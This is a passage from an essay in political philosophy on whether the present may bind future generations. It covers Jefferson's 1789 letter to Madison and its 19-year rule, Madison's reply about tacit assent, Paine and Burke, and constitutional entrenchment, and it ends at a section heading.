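# Respecting the autonomy of future generations: whether the present may impose its values and institutions

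## Three ways the present binds people not yet born

Intergenerational justice is the part of political philosophy that deals with what people owe to past and future generations. Much of the writing on it concerns resources, such as how much oil, clean air or public debt one generation should leave to the next. A narrower question is how much control the living may have over the people who come after them. People alive today write constitutions, bring up children and build cities, and so settle much about the lives of others who had no part in these decisions and might have decided otherwise. Philosophers and constitutional lawyers disagree about whether justice requires the living to leave their successors free to choose differently, what that freedom consists of, and when there is good reason to limit it.

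### Rules, values and built systems

The living bind later people through rules, through values and through the things they build. Rules are the most familiar of the three, and they include constitutions, public debts and trusts. Public debts fall on taxpayers who were unborn when the government borrowed, and trustees manage property on the instructions of a donor who may be long dead. The usual example of a binding rule is the United States Constitution, which delegates drafted in 1787 and the states ratified in 1788, and by which American judges still decide cases. Its drafters entrenched it, which means they made it harder to change than an ordinary law. A simple majority in Congress can repeal a tax law but cannot repeal a clause of the Constitution. A common way to entrench a rule is to require a two-thirds vote to change it.

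People pass on their values through upbringing, schooling and persuasion, and perhaps one day by more deliberately designing what their descendants want. A woman whose parents raised her in a strict faith may be legally free to leave it at twenty, but she will weigh that decision with a conscience and a sense of shame that they did much to form. Because her upbringing shapes what she wants to do, she may find its influence harder to notice than that of a law restricting what she may do.

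Built systems such as streets, power grids, technical standards and software can bind later generations. Christopher Latham Sholes introduced the QWERTY keyboard in the 1870s. Typists learned it, manufacturers copied it, and anyone who prefers another layout today must retrain while nearly everyone else uses QWERTY. Economists still argue about whether a better layout exists. Sholes shaped the working habits of most people who type without ordering anyone to use his keyboard.

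In practice, these channels can mix. Germany's Federal Climate Change Act set how much greenhouse gas the country could emit up to 2030. In March 2021 the German Constitutional Court held that these amounts violated fundamental rights, because they narrowed the options for cutting emissions after 2030 and so endangered practically every freedom those rights protect. The philosopher Axel Gosseries (2021) cites this order as a recent example in *Can We Rule the Future (and Does It Matter)?*, where he asks whether one generation can rule a later one. A later parliament could repeal the legal limits, but that would not remove the gas already emitted.

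A vote can undo some of these effects but not others, which is why the term "lock-in" is useful. Lock-in is an event after which some feature of society is much harder to change than before. It can happen through any of the three channels. One form is value lock-in, the lock-in of the values of those in power, which some writers fear advanced AI could cause.

### What "autonomy" may mean here

Calls to respect the autonomy of later generations are ambiguous because "autonomy" has at least three meanings in this literature, and a policy can promote autonomy in one sense while reducing it in another.

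Personal autonomy belongs to individuals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) defines it as the capacity to live by reasons and motives that are one's own and not the product of manipulation or other distorting forces. Most accounts require competence, meaning roughly rational thought and self-control, and authenticity, which often means that the person can reflect on her desires and endorse them. Autonomy differs from freedom of action because it concerns whether a person's wants are her own, not whether she can act on them. The liberal philosopher John Rawls built a version of the idea into his theory of justice. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises him, persons have a fundamental interest in being able to develop, revise and pursue a conception of the good, which is a view of what makes a life worth living. For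 later generations, the ability to revise is the important part. Everyone gets a first conception of the good from somebody else, so the influence of earlier people cannot by itself rule out personal autonomy. The test has to be something like whether the person can now examine what she received and give it up.

Collective autonomy belongs to a people. The political theorist David Miller describes a people as self-determining when it can decide which laws to impose on itself, free from outside domination. He takes the value of self-determination for granted and asks what makes a set of individuals a people, which is hard to answer across time. Thomas Jefferson likened generations to independent nations, holding that each is a people of its own. On that view an inherited constitution looks like foreign rule, but if a nation is one people over the centuries, the constitution looks more like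 a promise the nation made to itself.

The third meaning is the range of options, and philosophers dispute whether it is separate from personal autonomy or an ingredient of it. Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom*, counted it as an ingredient, along with appropriate mental abilities and independence, and held that the range must be adequate. Stephen Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, defends the requirement with Raz's example of a man who has fallen into a pit. Nobody pushed or tricked him, and his mind works well, but he has only trivial choices and cannot lead his life on his own terms. Because the man's trouble might simply be misery, Wall adds a second person, who happens to have exactly the life she wants but has no significant alternatives and no control over whether she gets it. Something still seems to be missing, and Wall thinks it is the control that only real options would give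 her. Davradou and Wood (2000), in *The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics*, extend the requirement to nature and argue that Raz's theory justifies environmental conservation in general.

One case separates all three meanings. Tim Meijers (2018), in *Justice Between Generations*, describes a scenario that he calls Cheap Justice. Generation 1 spends resources lavishly, destroys natural beauty and reduces the productive capacity of the planet. Through parenting and education it also instils in its children preferences that take very little to satisfy. Generation 2 ends up much poorer in resources and just as well off in welfare. Meijers uses the case to test welfarism, the view that justice is about the fair distribution of well-being, since an egalitarian who counts only welfare seems to have no ground for complaint. (Some welfarists accept this and keep their view.)

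Suppose, adding to the original example, that generation 2 inherits a working democracy with no entrenched laws, so a bare majority can change any law. Its collective autonomy is then as full as any people's has ever been, but its range of options has shrunk, because no majority can restore a forest within a lifetime. The description leaves open whether its members have personal autonomy. Pupils' modest preferences may well be their own if schools gave reasons for living modestly and taught them to question those reasons, but they are not if teachers concealed that forests had ever existed. The pupils are equally content in both cases, so their contentment can't show whether the preferences are their own.

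Conversely, a constitution that guarantees schooling and a free press, even if a majority objects, limits what a later people may decide together, and it does so to protect each member's ability to form and revise her own aims.

### Why the present cannot simply stand back

A person affected by a contemporary's decision usually has some recourse, such as refusing consent, holding out for better terms, or retaliating later. Someone not yet born has none of these. According to *Reciprocity, Boundaries, and Regression*, a critique of Alessandro Ferrara's theory of sovereignty across generations, she cannot be a genuine party to an agreement, because the living can commit themselves to duties toward the future but cannot bind the future to do anything in return. Power between contemporaries also shifts, so people who lose out now may be in charge a decade later. Between the living and remote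 generations, the asymmetry of power is permanent, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice*. Remote successors can at most abandon or spoil projects that the dead cared about, and philosophers disagree about whether that harms the dead.

The present also affects who will be born. The European Commission estimated in 2014 that the Erasmus programme, which pays for students to spend time at universities abroad, may have led to more than a million births. Most of these would very likely not have happened if none of the parents had taken part. The programme thus affected which people would exist and which would not, though no one intended this.

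Respecting the autonomy of a neighbour or a foreign country often means leaving them alone, and anyone who interferes has to justify it. The present cannot leave later people alone in this way, because both what it does and what it declines to do shape the world they inherit. A generation that repealed its constitution to free its successors would leave them a country without one, which might be worse. Parents who refuse to teach any moral views leave the job to schoolmates and advertisers. Even if a generation built nothing, later people would have to live among whatever was already standing. Declining to adopt a rule also has effects, as Gosseries points out, and they can be just as hard to reverse as the effects of adopting one.

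Because there is no neutral starting point, the living cannot avoid influencing later people, but some influences still wrong them. Parents, likewise, cannot avoid shaping a child, but they can wrong her by lying to her or keeping her from school. Attempts to decide which influences wrong later people often turn to two considerations: how hard it would be for them to undo what they inherit, and whether the influence works through their own judgement or bypasses it. Both are harder to assess because the living know roughly what human beings need but very little about what their descendants will care about.

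The question also assumes that later people can be wronged, which not everyone accepts. If a policy changes who comes into existence, as the Erasmus exchange programme did, the people who live with its bad results would not have existed without it, so it is hard to say that the policy made them worse off. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Some theorists also object that only someone able to claim or waive a right can have one, which excludes people in the remote future. Others ground rights in interests. On their view, it is enough that future people will have interests when they live and that present actions can severely frustrate those interests. The arguments that follow assume that the living can wrong people who do not yet exist.

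### Generations that overlap and generations that never meet

"Generation" can mean an age group, such as everyone now in their twenties, or a birth cohort, the people born in a given span of years. The second sense matters here because people stay in the same cohort as they age. Two cohorts overlap if some of their members are alive at the same time. For example, people born in 1950 overlap with people born in 2000 but not with people born in 2150.

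Much of what makes the relation peculiar is weaker where generations overlap. Children have no say in the constitution or religion they are born into, but they grow up and can then vote against their parents, argue with them and cut their pensions. The older generation knows this while it is still making decisions. The later generation is completely unable to reply only when the two never meet. But each generation overlaps with the next, and Anca Gheaus and Gosseries have both used this chain to derive duties about the distant future without assuming duties to it. In Meijers's summary, adults owe justice to the children now alive, those children will owe the same to their own children, and it would be wrong for today's adults to leave them unable to meet that obligation. The same reasoning applies to each later generation. Its advantage is that it never relies on a claim by a person who does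 not exist.

Whether rules can bind people beyond the overlap between generations is disputed. Gosseries argues that ruling people requires both prescribing to them and enforcing the prescription, and that enforcers must be alive at the same time as the people they enforce rules against. In his hypothetical example, Armenian law in 2021 requires special commemorations of the Armenian genocide on 24 April 2115 and 24 April 2215, but the Armenians abolish the duty in 2114. Nobody from 2021 can do anything about it, so on his account the dead can leave rules behind but cannot rule the people who come later. He allows one partial exception, which he calls enforcement through deprivation, because the living can sometimes remove the means by which later people would break a law.

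Magaña and González-Ricoy (2025), in *Intergenerational Subjection*, reply that the dead can rule through intermediaries. A line manager who enforces head office's policy on toilet breaks subjects the staff to head office, although she could in principle refuse. In the same way, they argue, past lawmakers subject later people to their will if they meant to guide them, and if later officials treat the inherited law as a reason for action and have the power to enforce it. Sholes does not subject later typists in this sense, because he commanded no one to use his keyboard. Unlike head office, which can dismiss a disobedient manager, the dead cannot dismiss a judge. Magaña and González-Ricoy accept that this weakens the hold of the dead, and they treat subjection as a matter of degree. Their strongest point is that a single official who ignores the constitution will face other officials who do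 not. Officials could all drop it together, but that is hard to coordinate.

Gosseries and his critics disagree less than they seem to. He concedes that inherited rules are hard to change, and they concede that the rules would lapse if all the living abandoned them. Both sides therefore agree that an old rule's force depends on the cooperation of people now alive. Built systems and physical damage depend on it much less, since a valley flooded by a dam stays flooded whether or not anyone accepts the reasons for building it.

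For this reason Gosseries doubts that ruling deserves the special attention it gets. Many theorists of democracy hold that only people subject to a law are entitled to a say in it. But destroying an island keeps later people off it far more reliably than a law against landing there. He finds it strange that the living should need democratic legitimacy to regulate the colour of future ice cream but not to decide whether humankind survives. A wider principle would not help in practice either, because future people cannot take part in present decisions. He concludes that their protection has to come from duties of justice and morality that the living impose on themselves.

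## Whether the dead may bind the living: Jefferson, Madison, Paine and Burke

Political writers use the phrase "the dead hand" for the rule of past decision-makers over people now living, through laws or instructions the living did not make. The best-known attack on it is a private letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison. Jefferson was in Paris as American minister to France in the late 1780s, so he missed the convention that wrote the United States Constitution. He followed the argument over it by post, chiefly through Madison, one of its main framers. According to *Intergenerational Justice in the United States Constitution*, the two men corresponded for two years about a bill of rights, and Jefferson's last contribution took up a larger question. In that letter, *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, dated 6 September 1789, he asked whether one generation has a right to bind another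 and answered that it does not.

### Jefferson's premises

Jefferson began with a claim he thought self-evident, that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". Usufruct is the Roman-law right to use another's property and keep what it yields, provided the property is left intact. Someone with the usufruct of an orchard may sell the apples but may not fell the trees. On this view the living have a right to the earth that holds against the dead, but there are limits on how they may use it. Jefferson relied on those limits when he objected that a man who could burden his land with debts lasting beyond his death might use up the yield of several generations to come. Elsewhere in the letter he wrote that the living may manage the earth as they please, which is more than a usufruct allows.

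Jefferson's second premise is that a society's rights are only the sum of its members' rights. He argued that when a landowner dies, his land goes back to society, and the child or creditor who receives it next does so under society's laws and not by natural right. No man, then, can by natural right oblige whoever takes over his land to pay his debts. If no single member can do this, all the members together cannot either.

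Jefferson's third premise is that no one could enforce such a debt. A court can make a son pay his father's creditors out of the estate because father, son and creditor live under one law. When one whole generation replaces another, no higher authority exists to make the heirs pay. Jefferson therefore compares generations to independent nations, which have only the law of nature between them.

Jefferson concluded that each generation receives the earth free of the previous one's debts, and he extended the reasoning to law. Governments deal with persons and property, and the living are masters of both, so their predecessors' laws and constitution expire with the people who made them. Enforcing them longer is "an act of force, and not of right". He had France in mind, where by this reasoning the French could undo entails (which kept land in one family by fixing its descent in advance), gifts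 of land to the church, hereditary offices and perpetual monopolies. Compensating the holders would be generous but not required, he thought, because they had bought what the seller had no right to sell.

The second premise, that a society's rights are only its members' rights added together, is the weak one. Societies claim powers that no individual has by nature, such as taxing people or outvoting them. If the premise were true, a majority would have no right to bind a minority, and Jefferson needed majority rule for the next step of his argument. The comparison with nations is also imperfect, because generations overlap and nobody moves from one to another as people move between countries.

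Jefferson wrote that each generation is master of its own persons. But neither he nor Madison mentioned in this exchange that Virginia law made the child of an enslaved mother a slave from birth. Both men held people under that law, and no other rule in their state gave the dead more power over the unborn.

Thomas Paine, the English-born pamphleteer of American independence, raised Jefferson's question before Jefferson did, as Cutterham shows in *Jefferson, Paine, and the Question of Generations*, though Jefferson believed that nobody in Europe or America had. In 1786 Paine published an attack on the Pennsylvania legislature for revoking the charter of the Bank of North America. He argued that a charter is a contract, and that the state that signed it remains the same body however often its assembly changes. A few pages later he wrote that his own generation had no right to govern those to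 follow, and he proposed a constitutional article under which every law would lapse after thirty years. The two positions are compatible if a state's contracts bind it for about a generation and no longer. Conner (2025), in *Jefferson and Madison Letters*, describes Paine and Jefferson debating the new Constitution with the Marquis de Lafayette in Paris in 1788, but the reservations he reports are about terms of office and a single president, not the rights of later generations.

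*The Earth Belongs in Usufruct to the Living* (Sloan 1993) calls Jefferson's starting premise a commonplace. A century earlier, Algernon Sidney and John Locke had used the idea of a common earth against Robert Filmer, the defender of royal power. In Jefferson's time it served the land reformers William Ogilvie and Thomas Spence as well as the respectable Archdeacon Paley. In a 1976 essay for the Virginia Quarterly Review, the historian Merrill Peterson adds a more immediate source, Richard Gem, the elderly English physician who was treating Jefferson that September and who liked to say that the living generation is sovereign. Peterson still credits Jefferson with first turning the sentiment into a theory. The attempt to calculate from mortality statistics when a law expires seems to be wholly Jefferson's own.

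### From Buffon's table to nineteen years

Jefferson first imagined a generation whose members are all born on the same day, come of age together at 21 and die together 34 years later. He took the figure of 34 years from mortality records, which gave it as the average remaining life of people aged 21. Such a generation could borrow for 34 years on the day it came of age, for 33 a year later, and for only one year when its members were 54.

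Jefferson at first overlooked the fact that real populations renew themselves daily. The letter puts the limit at 34 years throughout in the text that Project Gutenberg reproduces from an 1829 edition. Jefferson explained the correction in a note to Gem. An electorate contains people of every age above 21, many of them old, so half of them will be dead well before 34 years have passed.

To work out how long one generation could bind the next, Jefferson used a table by the French naturalist Buffon that listed 23,994 deaths by age. He imagined a society in which 23,994 people were born every year and died at the ages in the table. Its population would stay constant at 617,703, of whom 348,417 would be over 21. Half of the people alive at any moment would be dead in 24 years and 8 months, but that count includes children, who make no laws. Half of the adults would be dead in 18 years and 8 months,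 which he rounded to 19 years. He concluded that no debt, law or constitution could be valid for longer.

The Chicago edition of the letter has 1[8],675 people reaching 21 each year, with the 8 in an editor's brackets, and this figure does not fit the rest. In a population of constant size, the number of adults divided by the number who come of age each year is the average length of life after 21. With 18,675 arrivals that is 18.7 years, but Jefferson gave 34 a few lines earlier. If 18,675 people reached 21 every year, there would also have to be at least as many at every younger age, and so at least 392,175 people under 21, but his totals allow only 269,286. The note to Gem has 10,675, which gives an average of 32.6 further years and is consistent with his other figures. The slip does not affect the 19 years, which Jefferson did not derive from the number of arrivals.

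The 19-year mark matters for a second reason. If the number of adults stays constant, a new adult replaces each one who dies, so when half of the original adults have died, half of the electorate will have been too young to vote when the law passed. From then on, these newcomers outnumber the surviving original voters. In a growing population, they become the majority sooner. If the number of adults grew by a third over the 19 years, the surviving half of the original voters would make up only three-eighths of the electorate. The American population was growing faster than that.

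Majority voting complicates Jefferson's calculation further. If 60 per cent of adults vote for a constitution and the rest against, and deaths fall evenly on both sides, its supporters are no longer a majority of adults once a sixth of the original voters have died, which takes a few years. Jefferson's term works only if the whole generation, including the losing side, counts as the author of the law. The cut-off is also rough. In the eighteenth year nearly half the adults are repaying a loan they had no say in, and in the twentieth nearly half are released from a loan they took out.

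Anyone can repeat the calculation with a modern life table, whose T column gives the total number of years that 100,000 newborns will live beyond each age. If 100,000 people were born every year and death rates never changed, T at 21 would also be the number of people over 21. Ten years later, the survivors would be the people then over 31, so their number would be T at 31. Half of the original adults are therefore dead when T has dropped to half its value at 21. In recent American tables, T is about 5.7 million at 21 and reaches half of that between the ages of 50 and 51. A law's term would therefore be about thirty years, and a law passed in 1996 would be lapsing now.

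### Loans from Genoa, and why repeal is not enough

Jefferson illustrated the rule with two imaginary loans. In the first, Louis XIV and Louis XV borrow so much from Genoese lenders that the interest equals the whole income from French land. If the debt bound their successors, the French would have to give them the country and leave.

In Jefferson's second, subtler example, the generation of Louis XV borrows from the Genoese to eat, drink and be merry, and offers to pay nothing for 19 years and then 12⅝ per cent a year for ever. This is equivalent to an ordinary 5 per cent loan with the interest deferred. After 19 years at 5 per cent, a debt reaches 2.527 times its original size, and 5 per cent of that is about 12.63 per cent of the sum first lent. The lenders lose nothing by waiting, while the borrowers spend the money and pass on the first payment just as they lose their majority. In the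 earlier version, the delay is 34 years and the rate is 15 per cent, which is far too low, since 5 per cent compounded over 34 years would require about 26 per cent. Jefferson evidently recalculated the rate when he revised the mortality figures.

Jefferson wanted France to pay its existing debts, which he thought it could easily do, but to declare in its new constitution that any future debt would be void after 19 years. Lenders would then insist on repayment within that time. On a loan of a million at 5 per cent, a government would have to pay about 82,700 a year for 19 years, instead of paying 50,000 a year indefinitely and leaving the principal to its successors. Jefferson expected this to restrain wars, which governments fought on credit. He also suggested that Congress set the term of copyrights and patents at 19 years, rather than the 14 of English precedent, to get Americans used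 to the number.

Jefferson rejected the objection that later generations need no expiry date because they can repeal whatever they dislike. He argued, first, that anyone who raises it already concedes the right, since they offer repeal as an equivalent. Second, he argued that repeal is not equivalent, because no form of government lets a majority always get its way fairly and without obstruction. The people cannot all assemble, their representatives are unequally distributed and open to bribery, factions capture public councils, and every proposal has to pass various checks.

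Jefferson's argument depends on which side must overcome the obstacles to legislation. Under a power of repeal, opponents of an old law must win in every chamber and survive every veto, while its supporters need to prevail at only one of these points. If the law expires, its supporters must win at every point to re-enact it, and opponents need to block it at only one. Entrenchment gives an old rule a further advantage. Jefferson's point holds even if every legislator is honest. The modern sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless the legislature enacts it again, likewise puts the burden on the law's supporters.

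### Madison's three classes of acts

Jefferson did not send the letter until January, after he had returned to America. Madison replied on 4 February 1790 in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*. He called the idea a great one but objected that it did not fit the course of human affairs. He made a different argument about each of three kinds of acts of a political society: constitutions, laws that a legislature cannot revoke at will because they contain promises to somebody, and ordinary laws.

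Madison conceded that Jefferson's doctrine might be right in theory for constitutions, but he raised three objections. A government revised so often would lose the "prejudices in its favor" that come with age and that help even a very rational government. Each revision would stir up factions that might otherwise never form. And a constitution with a fixed end could leave the country with no lawful government if people failed to agree on the next one in time. Madison had already made the first objection in *The Federalist*, the essays urging ratification, where he warned against frequent appeals to the people because they deprive government of the veneration that comes with time.

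Jefferson could have answered that reverence for old arrangements stops the living from judging them, and Madison partly conceded this by calling such reverence "prejudices". Madison's warning of an interregnum is harder to dismiss. Jefferson argued that the power of repeal was not enough because obstacles in the legislature favour whatever is already in place, but Madison pointed out that the same obstacles would apply to renewal. A determined minority that can block the repeal of a bad law can also block the re-enactment of a good constitution. Automatic expiry would therefore protect a people against oppression by bad laws but expose it to anarchy if its constitution lapsed. The choice between repeal and expiry depends on whether a country has more reason to fear oppression or anarchy, and the answer may differ for a tax and for a constitution.

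Madison thought the doctrine was also wrong in theory when applied to promises and debts. He argued that if nature gave the earth to the living, they have a title only to the earth in its natural state. The dead cleared the fields and built the roads, and those who benefit from these improvements have an obligation in return. Madison thought the living could meet it only by carrying out the wishes the dead attached to the improvements.

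Madison replied to Jefferson that the living owe a debt for the improvements the dead have left them, and that they can repay it only by carrying out the wishes of the dead. The first claim is a strong reply to Jefferson's view that each generation receives the earth clear of encumbrances, because hardly anyone receives bare earth. The second is much weaker. People do not ordinarily owe obedience for a benefit they never asked for and could not refuse. Even if they owe something, they might repay it by leaving improvements of their own to the next generation. Madison's argument works best for loans. When a government borrows to build a harbour, the lender or the lender's heirs are alive and waiting to be repaid, and people who use the harbour but refuse to pay for it are taking something from the living.

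Madison also argued that a generation may borrow mainly to benefit its successors. Defeat by an invader harms people for generations, so those not yet born have an interest in a loan that prevents it, and 19 years might be too short a time to repay one. His example was the debt from the American war of independence. Jefferson had written that the United States owed nothing that it could not easily pay within the lifetime of its people, but Madison thought the debt far exceeded what his generation would have taken on for its own benefit. The federal government eventually paid off its debt in 1835, 45 years after Madison's letter.

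Madison wrote that the debts charged to the living must not exceed what the dead had advanced to them, and that few existing national debts would pass that test. On his principle France would owe nothing for Jefferson's second loan, since the borrowers spent the money on food and drink and left no harbour behind. Here the two men differ more over method than outcome, because Madison judges a debt by what it paid for and Jefferson only by its age. Jefferson's rule is far easier to apply, but it would void sound loans as well as corrupt ones.

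The objections to letting ordinary laws expire are practical. Property rights rest on these laws, so if they all expired, every title would lapse, and people who wanted the old distribution back would fight those who wanted a new one. Property would lose value as the expiry date approached. Steady work would pay less, and the shrewd and enterprising would gain at everyone else's expense. Jefferson could not easily deny any of this, because he held that inheritance depends on society's laws, not natural right.

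A legislature could avoid the crisis by renewing the laws before they expired, as Madison noted. But if it routinely renewed thousands of them in bulk, the vote would be little evidence of whether anyone still approved of them. That would weaken the main advantage of expiry, which was to make consent real.

### Tacit assent

Madison could see only one way out, the accepted doctrine that people tacitly assent to established laws and constitutions, and that one may infer their assent where they do not positively dissent. He then turned the point against Jefferson by asking what allows a majority to bind a minority. He thought its authority came from an agreement that people make for convenience, not from the law of nature, and that they might equally have chosen to require more than a majority. The agreement to follow majorities must itself have been unanimous, so a person who grows up in a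 society is bound by its majority only if she has joined that agreement. Unless she joined it tacitly, the society must either ask every newcomer for express consent or hold a new unanimous vote on every law whenever somebody comes of age.

Madison's objection is the best argument in his exchange with Jefferson. Suppose a citizen turns 21 one year after the country adopts a constitution. Jefferson's rule would bind this citizen to it for the next 18 years without a vote. Jefferson must say either that the citizen has tacitly accepted it, in which case others could tacitly accept it in the twentieth year, or that it has no authority over the citizen, in which case no law binds newcomers for even a day. He chose nineteen years because, by his reckoning, a majority of the original adults would have died by then. That matters morally only if majorities already have the right to bind people who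 did not agree, and Jefferson's premises about individuals do not establish that right.

Tacit assent faces serious objections, and the Scottish philosopher David Hume had set out the main one four decades earlier in *Of the Original Contract* (1748). He asked whether a poor peasant with no foreign language and no savings is free to leave his country. One might as well claim, he wrote, that a man consents to the captain's authority by staying on a ship, although others carried him aboard asleep and he would drown if he left. Silence is evidence of agreement only when a person could have objected without great hardship and the objection might have changed something. Jefferson's list of factions, bribes and unequal districts explains why people who dissent may still fail to change the law. Madison called the operation of the doctrine "dangerous", but he judged that wise institutions could remedy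 its dangers more easily than they could remedy the chaos of letting all laws expire. The strength of tacit assent therefore depends on how open a country's institutions are to dissent.

Hume's essay also contains the classic objection to treating generations as separate bodies. If one generation left all at once and another replaced it, as happens with silkworms and butterflies, the newcomers might choose a government without regard to their ancestors. But people are born and die every hour, so stability requires the young to conform, by and large, to the constitution they find. (Peterson attributes a similar remark about flowing waves to Madison, but it is not in Madison's letter.) Hume's point weakens the comparison of generations to independent nations, since no frontier separates one generation from the next. It weakens the 19-year rule less, because Jefferson designed that rule for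 a constantly changing population and counted the years from the date of each law, not from the birth of a generation. Jefferson and Hume both started from this constant turnover but drew opposite conclusions, because they disagreed about how much disorder frequent renewal of the laws would cause, which neither could measure.

Hume also denied that the founders' consent could bind their remote descendants. He thought people should obey an established government because society could not survive otherwise. His defence of inherited authority therefore does not depend on a contract with the dead or a tacit contract among the living.

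### Burke and Paine

The public quarrel began later in 1790, when the Irish-born politician Edmund Burke published *Reflections on the Revolution in France*. English admirers of the Revolution had claimed that the events of 1688, when James II fled and Parliament offered the crown to William and Mary, gave the English people the right to choose their own rulers. Burke replied that Parliament had done the opposite in 1689, when its members pledged loyalty to the new line for themselves, their heirs and their posterity for ever.

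Burke's deeper argument was that society is a contract that creates a partnership in science, art and every virtue. Merchants can dissolve a contract to trade in pepper or tobacco when it suits them, but he argued that this partnership must join the living with the dead and those not yet born, because no single generation can achieve its ends. If each generation remade the state to its taste, nothing would link one to the next, and people would be "little better than the flies of a summer" (quoted by Peterson in VQR).

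Burke and Jefferson agreed more than their politics suggest about how the living hold their inheritance. Burke described the living as temporary possessors and life-renters who must not lay waste to it, which is very nearly what a usufruct means. They disagreed about what the inheritance contains. For Jefferson it was land and its produce, and each generation could make new laws. Burke included the constitution, so a generation that pulled it down was destroying something it had a duty to preserve. He even used the entail, which Jefferson wanted the French to abolish, as a model of how a people should hold its liberties.

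Burke's case is plausible for things that take centuries to build and cannot easily be rebuilt, such as a habit of obeying courts. It is weaker as a defence of any particular rule. Burke granted that a state without the means of some change cannot preserve itself, so his partnership between generations allows the living to repair the institutions they inherit. Somebody has to decide what counts as repair, and because the dead and the unborn cannot take part, an appeal to the partnership is in practice always made by some living people against others.

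In *Rights of Man* (1791), Paine argued that the members of the Parliament of 1689 had every right to bind themselves and the people they represented, but that they had also claimed a right nobody has ever had, to bind posterity to the end of time. He said they might as well have passed an act to live for ever. He asked what rule could allow people who no longer exist to control people who do not yet exist, when the two can never meet. He called the wish to govern from beyond the grave "the most ridiculous and insolent of all tyrannies" (quoted in VQR).

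Paine's argument is decisive against Burke's reading of 1689. Parliament had just removed a king to whom earlier Parliaments had sworn loyalty, and it had no right to do so if such oaths bound posterity. The argument is weaker against Burke's idea of society as a partnership between the dead, the living and the unborn, because Burke could drop the claim that the dead command the living and still hold that the living are trustees. Paine also made a concession, without acknowledging it. He wrote that laws made in one generation remain in force in the next because the living do not repeal them, and that this failure to repeal passes for consent. That is Madison's tacit assent, and a retreat from the thirty-year limit that Paine had proposed five years before. Paine did not answer Jefferson's objection that people may fail to repeal a law because they are unable to pass the repeal.

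### From expiry to revision

France adopted the principle in Article 28 of the Declaration of the Rights of Man of 1793, the preface to its first republican constitution. Under the article, a people always has the right to review, reform and change its constitution, and one generation cannot subject future generations to its laws. The rule about future generations is Jefferson's conclusion almost word for word, but the right to change the constitution treats the people as a single lasting body with a standing power to amend, and the constitution had no expiry date. It did answer the complaint that the people cannot assemble. If a tenth of the local voters' assemblies in more than half of the departments asked for a revision, the legislature had to put the question to all of them. The French never used the procedure, since the revolutionary government suspended the constitution within months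 and never brought it into force.

Jefferson too moved from proposing that laws and constitutions expire to proposing that they be revised. In July 1816 he wrote to Samuel Kercheval, who was campaigning to reform Virginia's constitution of 1776. Jefferson said he did not advocate frequent and untried changes and thought it better to put up with moderate imperfections. But he believed laws must keep pace with the human mind, and he said that holding a society to its ancestors' arrangements was like making a man wear the coat that fitted him as a boy. He therefore wanted the constitution to provide an opportunity for revision every nineteen or twenty years, so that each generation of Virginians could repair it and hand it on. Small local wards would meet, vote yes or no and send in the result, so that the people could express their will without going through the legislature.

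In the same letter he claimed that two-thirds of the adults alive in 1776 had since died. His own table implies that more than three-quarters would have died after 40 years, because half of the adults die in the first 19 years and the survivors, being older, die faster after that. He had repeated in an 1813 letter to John Wayles Eppes that the earth belongs to the living. He was still arguing for this principle at 81, when he wrote in *Thomas Jefferson to John Cartwright, 5 June 1824* that the dead can hold no rights because they are "not even things", the matter of their bodies having passed into animals, plants and minerals.

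Jefferson's 1816 proposal meets most of Madison's objections. Property titles do not lapse on a fixed day and government is not interrupted, because the old constitution stays in force until voters approve a new one. But it also stays in force if they cannot agree on a replacement, and in 1789 Jefferson had called enforcing a constitution after most of its makers had died an act of force. His principle therefore gives people no reason to obey the old constitution in its twenty-first year.

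## Why today's majority should obey a constitution it did not make

Neither Jefferson's principle nor Madison's idea of tacit assent settles why people should obey an old constitution, and later theorists have looked for better reasons. They have described a constitution as a people's protection against its own lapses, as the commitment of a nation that outlives its members, as a settlement that spares people constant argument, and as a practice that living people accept for themselves.

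The United States Senate is a hard case for all of them. The Constitution gives every state two senators. At the 2020 census California had 39.5 million inhabitants and Wyoming 577,000, so each resident of Wyoming had about 68 times as much representation as a Californian. The nine largest states, with just over half of the country's people, elected 18 of the 100 senators, while the 26 smallest, with less than 18 per cent, elected 52. Even a constitutional amendment may not take away a state's equal vote without that state's consent. If 60 per cent of Americans wanted to distribute the seats by population, anyone who thinks they should obey the Constitution would have to explain why an agreement from 1787 should stop them.

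### Past majorities and unelected judges

In 1962 the American legal scholar Alexander Bickel coined the term "counter-majoritarian difficulty" for a problem with judicial review, the power of American judges to strike down laws that conflict with the Constitution. Federal judges are unelected and hold office for life, so when they strike down an act of Congress, they overrule representatives whom living voters chose. Bickel's problem is about which living people should decide, the judges or the elected representatives.

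The intergenerational counter-majoritarian difficulty is the problem of justifying rules that a past generation's majority made and that stop today's majority from acting. Bruce Ackerman called it "the intertemporal difficulty" in his 1984 lectures, which Dorf (2009) cites.

Bickel's objection is separate from the dead hand problem. If Americans elected their Supreme Court every two years, on the same day as the House of Representatives, voters could remove judges who defied them, and Bickel's objection would lose most of its force. But judges who applied the Constitution would still have to uphold the rule giving each state two senators. That rule hardly needs judges at all, because the Senate seats two members from each state. Bickel's objection can also apply to a new constitution. If a people adopts a constitution in January and its court strikes down a popular law in June, unelected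 judges have overruled elected legislators, although the voters who approved the constitution are still alive.

The legal philosopher Andrei Marmor argues in *Are Constitutions Legitimate?* (2007) that even a new constitution raises the intergenerational problem, so a constitution's age is not what matters most. Its makers claim authority over people not yet born, which a government that merely runs up debts does not do.

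A common reply is that constitutions are vague, so each generation can read its own views into phrases such as "cruel and unusual punishments". Marmor answers that the text and the precedents still rule out many readings. He also points out that flexibility eases one difficulty but worsens the other, because it shifts control over a constitution's meaning from its founders to judges. *Popular constitutionalism and relaxing the dead hand* proposes that citizens, not courts, should settle the meaning of open-ended provisions. That might ease both difficulties for "cruel and unusual punishments", but not for a provision that specifies an exact number, such as two.

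Both difficulties depend on majorities having a special claim to rule. Marmor starts from majority rule because a vote gives every person's opinion the same weight, which matters when people disagree reasonably. By that standard the founding looks worse than the phrase "past majority" suggests, because enslaved people, nearly all women and many poor men had no vote on the Constitution. The convention of 1787 approved equal representation of the states in the Senate by five state delegations to four, with one divided. In the 1790 census, the five states in favor had about 1.2 million inhabitants and the four opposed had about 1.5 million. The rule remains in place partly because it gives a veto to the present residents of small states, who have their own reasons for using it.

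### Ulysses and his successors

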